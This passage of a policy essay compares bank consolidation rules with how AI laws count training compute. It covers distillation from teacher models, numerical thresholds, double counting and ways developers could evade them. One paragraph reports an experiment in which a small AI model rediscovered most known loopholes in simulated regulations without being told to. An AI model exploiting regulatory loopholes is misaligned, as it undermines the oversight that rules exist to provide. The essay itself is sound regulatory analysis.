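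Mehta anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking would give false assurance, because they would look rigorous but lack the conditions that make them work. Mehta replies that pilot exercises should test and correct the measures first. That is reasonable, but nobody has run the exercises yet.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also borrows from financial accounting, comparing estimates of a closed model's compute to the "fair value" estimates accountants use for assets without a quoted price. A developer that buys a teacher model's outputs could start its estimate from what it paid and the market price of compute. That estimate would depend on the seller's profit margin, which outsiders rarely know.

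No published work seems to compare consolidation rules with compute counts item by item. Except where a source is named, the parallels below are original analysis, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Question | Banks | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| What does a narrow total include? | Assets of the company and of firms in which it owns most voting shares | The model's own pretraining |
| What does a wider total include? | Assets of vehicles that the company directs and has a significant stake in | The teacher's training as well |
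| Which numerical lines matter? | 3% outside equity, until 2003 | One third of the original compute (EU); 15% of the original compute (proposed) |
| What is exempt because of its form? | Qualifying special-purpose entities, until 2010 | Public synthetic data (EU) |
| Can two totals include the same item? | Not in consolidated accounts, but sometimes under capital rules | Yes, if every student's count includes the teacher |
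| Can the total fall? | Yes, if the company sells assets | Not for the same model |
| What does the total measure? | Assets that can lose value | Operations, a rough proxy for capability |

### Owning a model and using one

Counting only pretraining compute is like consolidating only the companies in which a firm owns most of the voting shares. Both tests are easy to apply, but both miss arrangements that let a company benefit from something it does not formally own. Counting the compute used to train a teacher model is like consolidating a conduit that a bank supports.

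When a bank supports its conduit, the conduit's losses can flow back to the bank, whereas a teacher model's support gives capabilities to its student. Modern consolidation tests can still apply to teachers because they cover a right to benefits as well as an obligation to absorb losses.

The ownership comparison also helps to explain why the European Union counts the training behind a reused checkpoint but not a teacher's training. A company that buys a crane reports it as an asset, whoever built it, while a company that hires one for a week reports only the hire charge. Similarly, a developer who starts from a checkpoint has acquired its weights, so the compute used to train them counts. A developer who uses a teacher model has in effect hired it, so only the compute for the teacher's forward passes counts.

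The comparison is weaker if the crane's owner exists only to serve one customer, as in the leases that gave rise to the 3% convention. Similarly, if a company trains a teacher model solely to produce data for its own student model, the teacher's training is in substance part of the student's.

### A test of power and benefit for teacher models

Under the American accounting rules in force since 2010, a company consolidates a vehicle if it directs the activities that matter most and has a potentially significant stake in the results. For a teacher model, those activities are the choices that determine its capabilities, such as its size, data and training methods. The stake is a potentially significant improvement in the student model. The test has to apply to the student's developer because a model does not direct anything.

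If one company trains both the teacher and the student, it has the power, and it also has the benefit unless the student learned very little from the teacher. The student's count would then include all of the teacher's training, just as a company that controls a vehicle reports all of its assets, even if outsiders own most of it. Keeping the teacher secret would not change this. Pistillo and Villalobos call an unreleased teacher "incognito" and note that detecting it depends on whether regulators check for models that a company never deploys.

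A company that buys a teacher model's outputs benefits from the teacher but has no power over it. The company writes the prompts and selects the answers, but the seller decides how to train the teacher and can end the arrangement. For example, the Atlantic Council reports that OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. If that is true, Alibaba benefited from a teacher whose owner was trying to keep it out. In both cases, the power test would leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's count. That is fair to an honest customer, who cannot know how much compute the teacher used, but it is a poor result for a safety law because the developer's lack of power over the teacher doesn't make the student less capable.

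The answer changes if the customer orders a teacher model built to its own specification, because the customer then makes the important decisions, even if the contract describes it as a buyer of data.

Joint projects are harder to account for, because no company consolidates a vehicle when unrelated companies share power over it. If compute were counted the same way, two laboratories could train a teacher model together, each distil a student from it, and both leave the teacher's compute out of their totals. *Practical Principles* addresses this by defining a developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership, though an informal arrangement might still fall outside that definition.

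Anyone who downloads a teacher's public weights has complete power over that copy, but somebody else has already made the most important decisions. The relevant questions are then who designed the teacher and which decisions remain, as with a vehicle on autopilot. A developer who runs a downloaded teacher unchanged did not design it and has little left to decide, so the teacher's training compute should not count toward the developer's total. If the developer fine-tunes the teacher first, it is sensible to add only the fine-tuning compute. Consolidation would not allow this, because it includes either all of a vehicle or none of it.

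Consolidation depends on who has control now, so a company that gives up control of a vehicle stops reporting its assets. Applied literally to compute, this test would let a developer remove its own teacher from the count by publishing the weights. A compute rule should instead depend on who had power when the training took place. *Practical Principles* reaches a similar result by counting a developer's own recent releases, but it suggests a window of only six months.

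### What the numerical lines encourage

The 3% convention, the European one-third test and the 15% proposal for fine-tuning all began as rough guides. They differ in how much a company gains by staying on the favorable side of the threshold.

With 3% outside equity, a company could remove all of a vehicle's assets from its balance sheet, so it had a strong reason to find the smallest acceptable investor. The 15% rule excludes much less, since the compute left out is at most 15% of the original.

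The one-third test is closer to the 3% convention, because a downstream modifier who stays below one third has no provider's duties for any part of the modified model. It also gives the modifier a reason to start from a model trained with more compute. Suppose a company adds 3 × 10^24 operations. If the original model took 8 × 10^24, the addition is 37.5% and the company becomes a provider. If the original took 9.5 × 10^24, the addition is under 32% and the company does not become a provider, even though the finished model took more compute in total.

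Several modifiers in a row can add much more compute. If the Commission accepts the model each company receives as the baseline, three unrelated companies that each add just under a third of that model's compute can bring the total to almost 2.4 times the original.

*Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that when US regulators extended export restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a listed firm, some firms used shell companies with 49.9% ownership. Regulators responded by treating a significant minority stake as a warning sign. The essay also describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a fairly small AI model worked under simulated versions of past regulations. Without being told to look for loopholes, it rediscovered 61% of the known ones. Simulations are easier than real compliance work, but the result suggests that finding the weak point in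 a numerical rule is becoming easier.

One remedy is to combine a numerical threshold with a power to cover companies that evade it. An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory body for companies with models above 10^26 operations, plus case-by-case designation of entrants clearly structured to evade that threshold. US bank regulators reserved a similar power in 2010. Such a power leaves honest developers with less certainty, but companies have less to gain from stopping just below a threshold.

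As another remedy, Mehta suggests that AI companies publish both their own estimate and a standardised one. The idea is based on how regulators responded when banks chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Publishing both figures would also suit European compute counts, where a developer can choose its method and report only one result.

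### Exemptions based on form

The European exemption for public synthetic data has the same weakness as the old accounting exemption for qualifying special-purpose entities, because both depend on something other than what the total is supposed to measure. A bank could keep a passive entity off its balance sheet no matter how much of the entity's risk it retained. Similarly, the compute used to generate synthetic data is left out of the count if the data is public, even when the data greatly improves the model.

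Publishing data disadvantages the developer, because competitors can use it, and lets outsiders inspect what the model learned from. The European exemption is therefore easier to defend than the accounting one. The Commission could keep the exemption for data that a developer finds and withdraw it for data that the developer generates.

### Counting the same teacher more than once

Consolidated accounts avoid double counting by cancelling items between members of a group. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, including a $20 loan to its conduit, and the conduit holds $20 of customers' loans. Adding the two balance sheets gives $120 in assets. Consolidation removes the internal loan, so the group reports $100.

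When several students' counts include the same teacher's compute, the repeated amounts do not cancel out. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways to attribute a teacher's compute to a student. The table applies them to the example student from earlier, whose own training took 5.5 × 10^24 operations. Running its teacher took 5 × 10^24, and training the teacher took 2 × 10^26.

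| Teacher's compute charged to the student | When the charge makes sense | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | The outputs already exist and cost nothing more | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Running only | The teacher already exists or has other uses | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Training only | The developer stores the outputs and reuses them for many students | 2.055 × 10^26 |
| Running and training | The teacher is new and serves one student | 2.105 × 10^26 |

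Researchers face the same choice when they report compute. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, counts the compute used to run the teacher model toward the totals for its distilled student models, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

A regulator could avoid double counting by dividing the teacher's training compute among its students, but a company could easily exploit this by training more students. With two students, each would have a total of about 1.1 × 10^26. Training a third would lower each total to about 7.7 × 10^25, bringing the first two students below 10^26.

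Double counting can be justified. Bank regulators accepted it in 2010 because each bank faced its own risk of loss, and five student models trained from one teacher can likewise each cause harm. The better objection to counting the teacher's full compute toward each student is that it exaggerates what each student can do.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's prediction error. For the same total compute, including the teacher's training, the formula always predicts a better result from ordinary training than from distilling one student of the same size. A student whose count, including its teacher's training, is 2.1 × 10^26 operations would therefore be weaker than an ordinary model trained with that amount. They also found that beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student,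 because the student can no longer imitate it well. Extra teacher training can thus raise the student's count while lowering its capability. These models are much smaller than those the laws target, but ordinary training should have the advantage at any size, since distilling a single student is an indirect way to use the compute.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the widest proposal. It would count every computation that could have affected a model, including the training of any model that produced its data, and so on backwards until a person made a significant change to the input. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that would test this limit, in which a large model discovers a better design and its developer uses that design to train a smaller model. The large model's training would count unless a person had significantly changed the design, and few developers are likely to record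 how much they changed it.

A power-and-benefit test has trouble with this case too, because the developer controls the large model and benefits from its discovery. A law that used the test would have to count only narrower benefits, such as training data or scores. A company-wide total avoids the problem because it counts each training run once, however many later models benefit from it.

### Totals that cannot fall

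A bank can reduce its total by selling assets, as Citigroup's investment vehicles did in 2007, but a developer cannot undo operations it has already run. The nearest equivalent to writing off a bad loan is abandoning a failed stretch of training and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. There is a good reason to leave out the abandoned steps, since they left nothing in the final weights, but the rule should exclude them explicitly. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens if models keep learning while people use them. A cumulative count would then grow for as long as the model stayed in service.

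Distillation is the main way to restart the compute count. A company whose model has passed 10^25 operations can use it to teach a new model that starts from random weights, and in Europe the new model's count excludes the old model's training. A bank that sells its loans gives up the future income from them, but the developer keeps the old model and passes most of its capabilities to the new one.

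Because compute counts only rise, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the 10^26 threshold, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A bank can leave strict supervision by shrinking, but a model whose capabilities have become ordinary can leave the strict category only if the law allows it. In Europe a provider can contest the presumption, but California and New York would have to change their definitions.

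### Losses and proxies

A bank can lose at most $100 on $100 of loans it owns, so adding a conduit's loans to its total adds a known exposure. Computing operations cause no harm by themselves, and their number doesn't limit the harm a model can cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are. Adding a teacher model's operations to a student model's total therefore adds an unknown amount of capability.

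The consequences of a small omission also differ. At an 8% capital requirement, a bank that hides $1 of ordinary loans avoids holding 8 cents of capital. A developer just above a compute threshold can escape a whole set of duties by omitting a fraction of 1% of the count, while a developer far above it gains nothing from the same omission. Duties that increased gradually with compute, as capital does with assets, would weaken the incentive to stop just below the threshold. Mehta recommends gradual increases for this reason, though a duty such as reporting serious incidents is hard to scale this way.

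Mehta also points out that auditors have no accounting identity for AI capability. In a balance sheet, assets must equal debts plus equity, and one company's debt is another's asset, so an error in one place often shows up somewhere else. The objection is right about capability but weaker for compute. A company's chips have a limited number of available hours, which must equal the time they spend on training, experiments, serving customers and standing idle. An auditor could compare the company's breakdown of those hours with its chip records or a cloud provider's bills. That would reveal missing chip time, but not a teacher model's training run that the company had labelled as an experiment.
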